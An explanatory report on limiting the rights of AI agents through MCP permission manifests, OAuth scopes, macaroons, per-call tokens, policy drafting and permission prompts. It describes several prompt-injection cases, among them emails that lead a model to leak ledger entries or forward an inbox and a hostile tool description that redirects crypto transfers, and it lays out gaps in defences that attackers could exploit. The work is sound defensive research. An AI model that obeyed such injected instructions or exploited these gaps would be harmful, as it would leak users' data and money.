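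Suppose the mail reader can also follow links, because some suppliers send a link to an invoice instead of attaching it. An attacker sends an email instructing the model to add the latest ledger entry to the end of a link and open it. If the model follows the instruction, the mail reader tries to contact the attacker's site, but the firewall blocks the connection and the ledger entry stays inside the company. The firewall also blocks links from honest suppliers until the company adds their sites to its list of allowed sites.

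The engine checks only the files, variables and connections that the server uses to carry out a tool call, not the call itself. The tool is described as reading messages, but nothing enforces this. Mail software normally reads and deletes messages over the same connection, so a request to empty the mailbox would also pass the firewall. Only a token with narrower rights, which the company has to obtain from the mail provider, would prevent it.

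### Which attacks AgentBound stopped

Bühler and colleagues first tested their own server, which tried to steal an SSH private key used to log in to other computers. Without a container, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. With file access blocked as well, it could not read the key. Either restriction would have prevented the theft, but blocking file access would still prevent it if the server later had a legitimate need for the network.

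They then ran four hostile or flawed servers from a public research collection.

| Server | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | The code swapped the map service's address for the attacker's while running | Blocked, because the new address was not on the list |
| Weather | The code swapped addresses in the same way | Blocked |
| Time | The tool's description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool | Not blocked |
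| WeChat | The server's database queries allowed SQL injection | Not blocked, because the server needs its database |

Another ten servers came from a collection built for security training. AgentBox stopped the attacks in six, including a server whose tool description changed after the user had come to trust it. It missed three, two of which only injected text into the model's input, and partly stopped one that combined several attacks. Across both collections, it blocked eight of 14 outright and missed five. Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBox prevents every attack that tries to use system resources outside the declared limits, and their tests support this. Their broader claim that it "effectively prevents malicious intents" is too strong, because AgentBox did not stop the time server's attack.

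The tests also started from good manifests. For the four research servers, the team hand-checked manifests generated from the original, harmless versions. For the training collection, they wrote the manifests themselves, and a tester granted the run-time permissions. The results therefore apply to a hostile server restricted by a correct manifest and an attentive user. The Android studies give reasons to doubt that both conditions will usually hold.

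### How accurately software can write the manifest

Few developers will write manifests unprompted, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator. GPT-5-mini reads a server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest five times, giving a reason for each permission. GPT-5 then checks the code again and merges the five drafts, mostly by removing unnecessary entries. The team ran the generator on 296 of the most popular MCP servers and spent $99.25 in total, including a second run with Android's permission list for comparison.

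According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables and 74.1% read files. Many popular servers therefore legitimately need enough access to steal data, since they can both read it and send it out. For these servers, the general permissions rule out very little, so the protection comes from the narrower limits set at run time.

The abstract gives the generator's accuracy as 80.9%. The team asked the maintainers of 96 servers whether the manifests generated for them were right. Seventy-one did not respond, four were still discussing the question, 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it. The 80.9% is the 17 acceptances out of the 21 manifests that were either accepted or rejected. The maintainers who rejected manifests objected to excess permissions, such as access to the whole environment for a server that used a few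 variables, or permission to read files for one that only contacted web services.

In a second, larger comparison, two members of the team wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, taking eight hours each. The generator agreed with them on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or about 96%, and produced an identical manifest for 28 servers. Agreement was high partly because a typical server needs only about three of the 17 permissions the team scored, so an empty manifest would probably have matched on around four decisions in five. Most of the errors were of the safer kind. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator left out a permission that the human had included. Under a rule that refuses everything not listed, such an omission makes the tool fail, and its user will notice. In the other six, the generator granted an unneeded permission, and nothing would have drawn attention to it.

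### What a tool declares about itself

An MCP server can describe a tool's behaviour with four yes-or-no annotations, which are easy to mistake for a manifest. They cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. A host might skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not check these annotations against the tool's code. When the annotations were under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint. In a March post, MCP's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gave the example of a server that marks a tool as read-only and deletes the user's files anyway. They wrote that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot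 leak data should get it from network controls or sandboxing.

The Model Context Protocol specification, updated on 28 July 2026, requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution and says the protocol itself cannot enforce its safety principles at the protocol level. So a company can trust annotations only as much as it already trusts whoever runs the server. It can rely on them for servers that its own staff maintain.

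Many tool annotations also give little information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted the annotations on 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. About two thirds set the field for destructive behaviour, but most of those were also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a classification that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. The study did not call any tools, so it cannot show how many of the declarations were true.

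A tool's description also matters because a hostile one acts as a prompt injection, as with the time server. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises developers to update descriptions whenever the code changes and to isolate tools whose behaviour is uncertain. A manifest still confines a tool whose description is false, but it doesn't stop the description from misleading the model.

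### What an enforced manifest leaves open

A manifest can limit which resources a tool uses, but not what it uses them for. The ledger tool needs to read the ledger to match an invoice, and the same permission lets it read the ledger on a competitor's behalf. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of "skills" (packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent), gives the example of a tool for analysing software projects, whose actions can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. A fixed list of permissions cannot express that difference, so someone would have to choose permissions for each task.

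In a test on working agents, roughly half of the attacks that succeeded without a permission manifest still worked with one. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave skills an Android-style manifest and checked the agent's actions against it as it ran. On a benchmark of skills with hidden hostile instructions, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before with Gemini CLI and Claude Code, and slightly fewer with Codex CLI. After analysing the errors, Pan and colleagues concluded that some high-risk permissions needed finer limits, especially lists of allowed targets. SkillGuard also uses a model to work out which permissions a shell command needs, so part of its enforcement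 depends on the model's judgement.

A list of allowed targets does not control what the tool sends to them. A mail reader may be allowed to contact only `mail.example.com`, but if that provider also hosts an attacker's mailbox, hostile code in the mail reader could log in there with the attacker's password and save supplier correspondence as a draft. The firewall would record an ordinary connection to an approved address. A tool allowed to use a shared service can in practice send data to any of that service's customers, unless something inspects the traffic or restricts the connection to one account.

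Separate manifests also don't show what tools can do in combination. The MCP maintainers cite the "lethal trifecta" described by the programmer Simon Willison: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice service has all three, through its ledger lookup, its mail reader and the reference field on its payments. Even if each tool's manifest granted only the permissions it needs, an attacker could use the three together to send out ledger entries. The maintainers therefore treat the risk as a property of the whole session.

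A manifest is only as trustworthy as the person or program that wrote it. A dishonest developer can list the attacker's address along with the legitimate one, and the engine will open the firewall to both. A generator that reads the developer's code has the same weakness, because it will list whatever permissions the malicious code uses. Someone other than the author has to compare the manifest with what the tool is for.

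Software can do part of this work. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested two methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Analysing the code without running it caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the tool could not yet parse JavaScript properly. Running the servers in a sandbox and watching their behaviour caught all seven JavaScript servers. The test gives little evidence about how well these methods would catch subtler vulnerabilities, or how often they would flag a safe server.

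*Aletheia* (2026) offers a way to find unnecessary permissions. It runs a coding task in a sandbox with all the permissions a project's rules request, then removes them one at a time and checks whether the task still succeeds. Applied to the mail reader, this test would show that the reader works without access to any folder. It would also show that the attacker's address is unnecessary, which is reason enough to delete it, but not that the address is hostile.

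## How do scoped credentials pass limited rights to an AI service?

The mail reader's manifest lets it connect to the mail provider, but the token it presents determines whether it can delete messages. Inside one computer, a set-up program can give the host a reference to an object, but the mail provider and the bank run on other companies' machines. The invoice service therefore has to prove its rights by sending them a credential, usually a string of characters. A scoped credential is valid only for stated actions and resources and for a stated time.

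### OAuth scopes

Many web services issue scoped credentials through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, in which a calendar service reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in to an authorization server trusted by the airline and approves the calendar service's request. The server issues an access token, which the calendar service sends to the airline with each request.

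Scopes are short labels, such as `files:read` and `files:write`, that limit what a token allows. The service that holds the data decides what each one covers. If the bank offers only `accounts:read` and `payments:write`, the invoice service needs the second, which would let it pay any amount to anyone. South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits what a service can use or modify, from task scoping, which limits the jobs it may do. Paying invoice 118 to supplier 3 is a task, and neither of the bank's scopes can limit the service to it.

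Developers often increase the risk by requesting broad scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attacker who finds a token with the scopes `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*` in a log. The attacker can use every tool these scopes cover without triggering another approval prompt, and revoking the token disrupts all the work that depends on it. The guidance also warns server developers not to rely on a token's scopes without doing their own checks.

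OAuth also assumes that a person is present to give consent and that access passes in a single step from one client to one service, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards. An invoice service that runs overnight and calls helpers fits neither assumption. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the service reuse the user's own token or give it a fixed key with broad access.

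### What MCP requires of a token

MCP's authorization rules build on a draft revision of OAuth. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes MCP's 28 July 2026 revision as a tightening of security in response to confused-deputy failures and to servers accepting tokens meant for other servers. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the process as follows.

1. The host contacts an MCP server without a token. The server refuses, points the host to its authorization server and should list the scopes it needs.
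2. The host sends the user to that authorization server and names the MCP server it wants to use in a field called `resource`.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server issues a token.
4. The host sends the token with every request, and the MCP server must check that the token was issued for it.

Suppose the company also connects its host to a currency-conversion server run by a stranger, and both that server and the ledger server trust the same authorization server. Without the check in step 4, the stranger could take the token sent to the currency server and use it to read the accounts on the ledger server. The check works only if the authorization server records the intended recipient in the token, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that some authorization servers may not support this.

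The same document forbids an MCP server from passing on the token it received. If the ledger server needs data from the company's accounting software, it must obtain a separate token. Otherwise the accounting software's logs could attribute the request to the wrong party, and a client could use its token to access the accounting software directly, bypassing the ledger server's limits.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules cover only servers that the host reaches over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment, as the mail reader does with `MAILBOX_TOKEN`. For HTTP servers, the specification recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them.

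The MCP specification can widen a service's rights because the host requests every scope on the server's published list if the server does not state which ones it needs. According to MCP's security guidance, a general-purpose host does not know enough to choose, so the authorization server and the user decide on the consent screen. The list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the guidance describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. The Android studies also give little reason to expect users to notice the extra scopes.

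The second rule applies when a service attempts something its token does not cover. The server replies with the missing scopes, and the host should request a new token that covers them and every scope it requested before. If the invoice service needs to cancel a payment even once, the host will include that right whenever it later asks for more scopes.

*The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, takes the opposite approach. An operator sets a ceiling on rights when a task starts, and later requests for more scopes cannot exceed it. The ceiling includes only rights shared by the task's template, the person who started the task and the service itself. Some events lower it further. For example, when a service reads a protected ledger, the system removes the service's access to outside addresses before releasing the data. Only a newly authorized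 task can regain the lost rights.

The MCP specification also has no policy for the arguments of a call. A server may use a call's arguments to determine which scopes it needs, so the bank could require an extra scope for payments above £1,000. Each server's developers have to define and enforce such rules themselves.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. Holders can do this without contacting the service that issued the token, but they cannot remove any caveats.

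The design relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code. Suppose the bank issues a macaroon for the company's account, and the host restricts it for a helper service.

```
s0 = HMAC(bank_key, "token 7041")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee = supplier 3")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 500")
```

The bank gives the host the text "token 7041" and the code `s0`. The host adds two caveats, using each code as the key to compute the next, and gives the helper the token text, both caveats and `s2`. The helper can add a time limit by using `s2` as a key. The helper would need `s1` to remove the limit on the amount, but it never received `s1` and cannot compute it.

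When the helper sends a payment order, the bank uses its own key to recompute the chain over the text it received and compares the result with the final code. It then checks that the order satisfies every caveat, so adding a later caveat of `amount <= 5000` would not raise the limit.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as confirmation from the company's approval system that the finance manager has agreed to the payment. The helper obtains this proof, which is itself a macaroon and may be valid for only seconds, and sends it with the original macaroon. The bank needs no direct relationship with the approval system. Software ties the proof to the macaroon it accompanies, so a dishonest recipient cannot reuse it elsewhere.

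The payment object in the earlier Python example enforced similar limits, but it had to forward every payment. Birgisson and colleagues point out that a forwarding service adds delay and another party to trust, and that asking the bank for a new restricted token takes an extra request. With a macaroon, the host adds the limits once and the helper deals directly with the bank.

The bank still has to understand the caveats, because a limit on the amount has no effect unless the bank's software compares the amount with it. Only the bank can verify an HMAC-based macaroon, because verification requires its secret key, and sharing that key would let others rewrite the caveats. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant that avoids this problem.

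A macaroon is also a string, so anyone who copies it can use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular device or address. The host could also carelessly give the helper the unrestricted version. Macaroons belong in the keys column of the earlier comparison of capabilities.

Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, though the usual OAuth fields, such as scope, intended recipient and expiry time, can serve as caveats.

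### AgentCap's token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies short-lived tokens to individual tool calls. When a model requests a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for it. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the MCP server.

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | Service, session |
| What it permits | Action, resource, declared intent |
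| How much | Time of issue, expiry time, number of calls |
| State of the session at issue | Trust score, prerequisites, groups of rights that the session must not combine |
| Records | The token's identifier, a reference to the audit record |

Suresh and Gao call these tokens capabilities. But each token names its holder, and the gateway rejects it if anyone else presents it, whereas `pay` in the Python example works for any program that holds it.

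The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the service for earlier anomalies.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. The protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this tool.
5. The service's trust score meets the tool's threshold.
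6. The service holds valid tokens, from the same session, for everything the tool depends on.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination of rights.

The third condition is a provenance check, which contributed to lower attack success rates in all four of Suresh and Gao's benchmark comparisons. The fourth gives less protection than it seems to, because the model declares the intent, and an attacker who has misled the model could have it describe a fraudulent transfer as a bill payment. Suresh and Gao use the declaration to prevent a token issued for one purpose from being used for another, and do not treat it as trustworthy.

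The gateway verifies the policy engine's signature, which it can do without contacting the engine. It also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that it has calls left, that the right service is presenting it, and that its action and resource match the request.

Neither the token's fields nor this list includes the call's arguments. The engine checks the recipient when it issues the token, so AgentCap relies on its wrapper, the software that relays the model's calls, to send the gateway the same recipient. Suresh and Gao assume the wrapper is trustworthy. Silverlock avoids this gap by requiring the host to freeze the complete request, authorize it and then execute it unchanged.

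Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and checking one took 79.9, so a company would save little time by issuing one token for a whole session.

### Passing a token down a chain

A service that holds an AgentCap token can delegate it to a helper in the same session if the policy allows that kind of delegation. The child token must keep the parent's action and resource. Its number of calls and its expiry time can be no greater than the parent's. Its remaining depth, meaning how many more times holders can delegate the right, must be strictly smaller. In symbols, with a prime marking the child:

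a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose a parent token allows 3 calls, expires in 60 seconds and has a remaining depth of 2.

| Child requested | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 call, 30 seconds, depth 1 | Allowed |
| 5 calls, 30 seconds, depth 1 | Refused, because the parent has only 3 calls |
| 3 calls, 60 seconds, depth 2 | Refused, because the depth has not fallen |
| 1 call, 30 seconds, depth 1, requested when the parent has 20 seconds left | Refused, because the child would outlast the parent |

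The first child can create a child token with a depth of 0, which can't create another. Whenever the last holder makes a call, the gateway checks every link in the chain, including whether anyone has revoked a token further up. Revoking the parent therefore disables the whole chain, as turning off Redell's forwarding object does.

The rule has two gaps. First, it compares each child token with its parent but does not add the children's limits together. A parent with 3 calls could create two children with 3 calls each, and they could make 6 calls in total unless the gateway also counts their calls against the parent's limit. Second, a child token must cover exactly the same resource as its parent, so delegation cannot narrow it. The host can use a macaroon to limit a helper to supplier 3, but if an AgentCap token covers all transfers from an account, every token delegated from it does too.

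### What AgentCap's banking policy leaves open

Suresh and Gao print the part of their banking policy that governs sending money.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write to the bank account's transfers |
| Permitted intents | Paying a bill or sending a payment |
| Minimum trust score | 0.8 |
| Prerequisite | A valid token for reading the balance |
| Lifetime and budget | 30 seconds, 1 call |
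| Exclusion group | Financial writes |
| Protected arguments | The recipient |

The policy does not limit the payment amount, and the prerequisite only lets the service read the balance. If an attacker takes over a genuine supplier's mailbox and sends an inflated invoice, the recipient can pass the provenance check and a single call can empty the account.

The policy language has no field for limiting the size of a numerical argument. A policy author could add the amount to the protected arguments, and AgentCap would then reject an amount supported only by untrusted text. This would work for the invoice service if the author marked the ledger's amounts as trusted, since an inflated figure in an email would not match any amount in the ledger. A fixed limit like the one in the payment object would require code in the payment tool or a limit at the bank.

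The budget also applies to each token separately. None of the seven conditions counts earlier tokens, so the service can request another as soon as it has used the first. The policy therefore doesn't cap the number of payments in a session.

Under the default settings, the trust score causes a different problem, because anyone who can send an email that provokes a single refused call could delay the company's payments. The score starts at 0.8. Each anomaly, including any refused request, multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes one hundredth of the gap to 1. One refusal lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, which is too low for a payment, and by these formulas it takes 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8.

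### Holding a token or using a proxy

The invoice service can hold a short-lived token and send it to the bank itself, or it can send its requests through a proxy that attaches the credential. This choice combines two questions that *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, a Help Net Security interview with Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, treats separately. How long a credential lasts determines how long a stolen copy stays useful, and whether the service ever holds the credential determines whether it can leak from the service.

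A service that holds its own token needs fewer components, but the token may end up in the model's input or in a log. Thakker also warns against leaving a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens, in the same environment, because it is in effect a long-lived secret. He recommends tying the token to the machine that requested it. One standard for this, DPoP, requires the sender to prove with each request that it holds a particular key. Silverlock notes that the proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the tool's arguments, so a changed payee would go undetected.

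With a proxy, the model never receives the credential, so it cannot reveal it. Where a bank or supplier accepts only a fixed key, only a proxy can keep that key from the service. Thakker considers the strongest arrangement to be a proxy that checks which service is calling, obtains a short-lived credential for that call and attaches it to the outgoing request.

Neither arrangement stops a misled service from misusing its legitimate access. If the model requests a payment to the wrong supplier, the proxy attaches a valid credential and the bank pays. Thakker describes a proxy that attaches credentials to any request as a confused deputy waiting for instructions. He also warns against proxies that forward the caller's own token to other systems, or that use one shared credential for every service, which makes the services indistinguishable in the logs. Storing the secret on the same machine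 as the service has "only moved it". A proxy needs its own rules about which service may request what and from where. The payment object provided such rules through its supplier list and ceiling.

### Recording on whose behalf a service acts

If the invoice service uses the clerk's login, the bank's records will show only the clerk. Thakker rules this out and recommends giving every service its own identity. A service that does a job for the whole business, like the invoice service, acts under that identity alone. A service that does a task for one person also sends that person's identity with each request, and it can do only what both the service and the person are allowed to do.

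South and colleagues call their version of this "authenticated delegation." A bank or website that receives a request should be able to verify that it comes from an AI system, that the system acts for a particular person, and that the person has authorized such actions. They propose three linked tokens.

- The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the AI system and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
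- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states the limits and expiry time of the permission. It can also include an address where others can check whether the user has revoked it.

Suppose a clerk asks an AI service to book a flight. The clerk authorizes the service to buy from one booking site, which stores the card and enforces a spending limit. This way, the clerk doesn't have to put the card number in the model's input or ask the model to keep to a budget.

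South and colleagues also describe a text-only system that a doctor uses to produce diagnoses. It logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials but cannot process a video assessment in the records. If the agent-ID token included this limitation, the portal could prompt a person to review the video.

OAuth's token exchange already does part of this. The authorization server issues a new token that names the user and the AI service in separate fields. Nested fields can record earlier links in the delegation chain, although Silverlock notes that existing standards handle one step of delegation better than many. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard OpenID Connect, would require systems to validate the whole chain and ensure that nobody delegates more rights than they hold.

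A delegation token proves that the clerk authorized the service to pay suppliers until Friday, but not that the clerk wanted a particular payment. The protection also depends on who can use the clerk's signing key. If the host could use it, an attacker who controlled the host could sign a new token with wider limits, and the bank would accept it as the clerk's own decision.

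## Who decides which rights a task needs, and how accurately?

Manifests, scopes and tokens can restrict an AI service to a list of rights, but someone first has to decide what goes on the list. A conventional program's developer can do this because the program has a fixed job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares Android apps with general assistants. An Android developer picks from a set of permissions, and a reviewer can inspect the app's code to see why it needs each one. A general assistant has no such code to inspect, because its user types a request in plain language and the model works out the steps as it goes.

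In their example, a user tells a browser assistant to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track problems in their code. The task needs the right to open that issue and write in its comment box, and no other access to the user's account. The user doesn't mention these rights and may know nothing about security. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the assistant no longer needs the right to comment. But its input now includes text that strangers may have written, and software that works out the new rights from the whole conversation will process that text too. Clearing the conversation first avoids this, but the assistant loses what it has learned.

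Whoever or whatever chooses a task's rights can grant too many or too few. An attacker or a mistaken model could misuse a right the task doesn't need. If the task lacks a right it needs, it fails or has to interrupt someone to ask for it.

### Policies that people write in advance

A person can write the invoice service's policy because the service does the same job every day. A general assistant's policy has to cover every task that might come up, so it ends up broad.

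Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how broad permissions were in an invented company with six departments. The 600 synthetic test requests come from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Each is labeled with the fewest rights it needs from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Reviewers checked 60 of the labels and, after settling disagreements, matched them almost perfectly.

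Noyan gave each department a fixed ceiling of rights and counted a high-risk right three times as heavily as a low-risk one. The ceilings removed 27.9% of the weighted total held by an assistant with all 15 rights. Only five of the 600 tasks needed a right outside their department's ceiling, partly because Noyan had revised the company policy and the dataset together to remove most of the conflicts.

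### Asking the user

Another approach is to start the assistant with no rights and have the user approve each addition. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary code to keep each addition small. The model submits a plan listing its intended calls to services such as Gmail or Slack. MiniScope works out the narrowest OAuth scopes that cover the plan and shows the user any that the assistant lacks. The user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials and checks every call against the approved scopes.

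MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to list the methods (operations) that each scope allows. It places one scope above another in a hierarchy if the first allows everything the second does and more. A scope's name is a poor guide to how much it allows. For example, Google Calendar's scope for reading public events allows more methods than its scope for reading events in general.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the smallest total, because several scopes may allow the same method. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. Suppose a plan contains two calls. Scope A allows four methods, including the first call. Scope B allows four different methods, including the second. Scope C allows six, including both. Picking the narrowest scope for each call gives A and B, with eight methods between them, when C would do with six.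 MiniScope therefore solves an integer linear program:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that at least one chosen scope allows each call in the plan

Here x(v) is 1 if scope v is chosen and 0 if not, and cost(v) depends on how many methods the scope allows.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications. They also gave five language models the same plans and documentation and told them to choose the least privilege. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the best set of scopes 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT 5's choices allowed on average 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and the weakest model's choices allowed 2.19 times as many. The three proprietary models rarely left out a scope the plan needed, except with Outlook's mail and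 calendar. MiniScope makes no errors in this comparison because its own answers are used as the correct ones.

MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. When GPT 5 chose the scopes instead, a request across several applications took about 20 seconds, up from about 5, and cost an estimated $0.063 more.

MiniScope's solver finds the smallest set of rights for the plan, but the plan comes from a model that Zhu and colleagues do not trust. If an email causes the model to add "delete this message" to its plan, MiniScope will correctly calculate that deletion needs a broader scope and request it. Only the user can tell that the task didn't require deleting anything. If the user has already granted the broader scope, MiniScope shows no prompt.

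### How often people approve

The best published figures on such prompts come from Anthropic, whose programming assistant Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so these rates do not prove that users are careless. To find out whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

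Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with one of its own product features, and the testers weren't protecting their own files, so they may have taken less care than people do with their own work. But the Android studies found similar inattention among users with no such artificial setting, and other figures from Anthropic suggest that real users try to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

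A permission prompt that stops about one dangerous request in seven gives little protection against an attacker who can try again. Prompts also become less effective with use, so a system that asks less often should get better decisions. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope would interrupt the user on 18% to 60% of them, depending on the user's habits. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts, but only because the assistant already held every right it had requested.

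How carefully people review a prompt may also depend on what it describes. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste, not safety, but they show that people do read plans. For the invoice service, this is a reason to ask the finance manager to approve a day's list of payments rather than each ledger lookup.

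### Letting a model draft the policy

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy as rules about which tools the service may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code enforces the rules and refuses any call that matches none of them. The model also proposes changes during the task, so the policy can account for facts unknown at the start.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

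1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email says to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for reading email, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack.
3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name. The model proposes restricting Slack messages to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this misleads the model that drafts the policy, it proposes adding the tool for sending email.

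A solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed rules, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, as in step 3, it takes effect at once. The additions in steps 2 and 4 need approval. The operator can leave that decision to a person or have approval granted or refused automatically. So the service's rights never grow without approval, even if the model drafts a bad policy.

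In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in simulated office tasks, 6% of the updates needed approval, and Progent greatly reduced the number of successful attacks. An approver who sees so few requests is less likely to tire of them. But the solver cannot distinguish step 2 from step 4, because both are expansions prompted by an email. The approver has to know that the user meant to follow Alice's instructions and not the stranger's. The solver also has nothing to compare the first policy with, so if the model drafts that policy too broadly, the agent has excess rights from the start.

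### Why the two errors trade off

Software can also predict which rights a task needs from the wording of the request, before the service starts work. A classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, gives each right a score between 0 and 1 based on how likely the task is to need it. The system grants every right whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose a clerk tells the invoice service to "settle invoice 118 and let the supplier know", and the classifier returns these invented scores.

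| Right | Score | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier mailbox | 0.96 | Yes |
| Read the ledger | 0.94 | Yes |
| Pay an invoice | 0.85 | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 0.62 | No |
| Send email outside the company | 0.55 | Yes |

With a threshold of 0.5, the service gets all five rights, including one that would let it redirect every future payment meant for that supplier. With a threshold of 0.7, it gets three and can't notify the supplier of the payment. No threshold grants exactly the rights the task needs, because an unneeded right has a higher score than a needed one. With the scores fixed, the company can grant fewer unneeded rights only by risking withholding more needed ones, and vice versa.

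The company could set separate thresholds, say 0.8 for paying and for changing bank details and 0.5 for everything else. This gives the correct answer here. But the service may refuse a clerk who asks it to update a supplier's bank details and pay invoice 119, if the classifier scores the change of bank details at 0.75. The company would probably accept the resulting delay, since a false change of bank details is a common way to steal a payment.

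Noyan set thresholds in this way and tested two classifiers on 100 of the 600 synthetic requests. RoBERTa-large, a small language model, was trained on the other 500. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model, received six examples. In the table, excess risk is the total weight of the unneeded rights granted for a task, averaged over all tasks. The weights of all 15 rights add up to 31, so that is the maximum.

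| Thresholds for high-, medium- and low-risk rights | RoBERTa: excess risk | RoBERTa: tasks refused a needed right | Haiku: excess risk | Haiku: tasks refused a needed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 1.26 | 11% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

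At the middle setting, RoBERTa granted at least one unneeded right in 23% of tasks and Haiku in 42%. Before the tests, Noyan had set a standard for use in a real company. A model had to refuse a needed right in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its precision, the share of granted rights that tasks needed, had to average at least 90% over the 15 rights. Neither model met the standard at any setting.

Anthropic found the same trade-off in real use. Its replacement for permission prompts runs a fast model-based check on each risky action, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the fast one blocks. The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With both checks, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones. The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 harmful actions, while the harmless actions came from 10,000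 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's checks blocked 89% of the planted commands that most testers approved.

Better scores or more precise rights can reduce both errors at once. When Noyan used a fixed list of allowed cases to decide about external email, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of tasks refused a needed right fell from 21% to 18%. The right to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk. That right covers both harmless and sensitive data, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. Splitting it into a separate right for each would probably help more than a better model.

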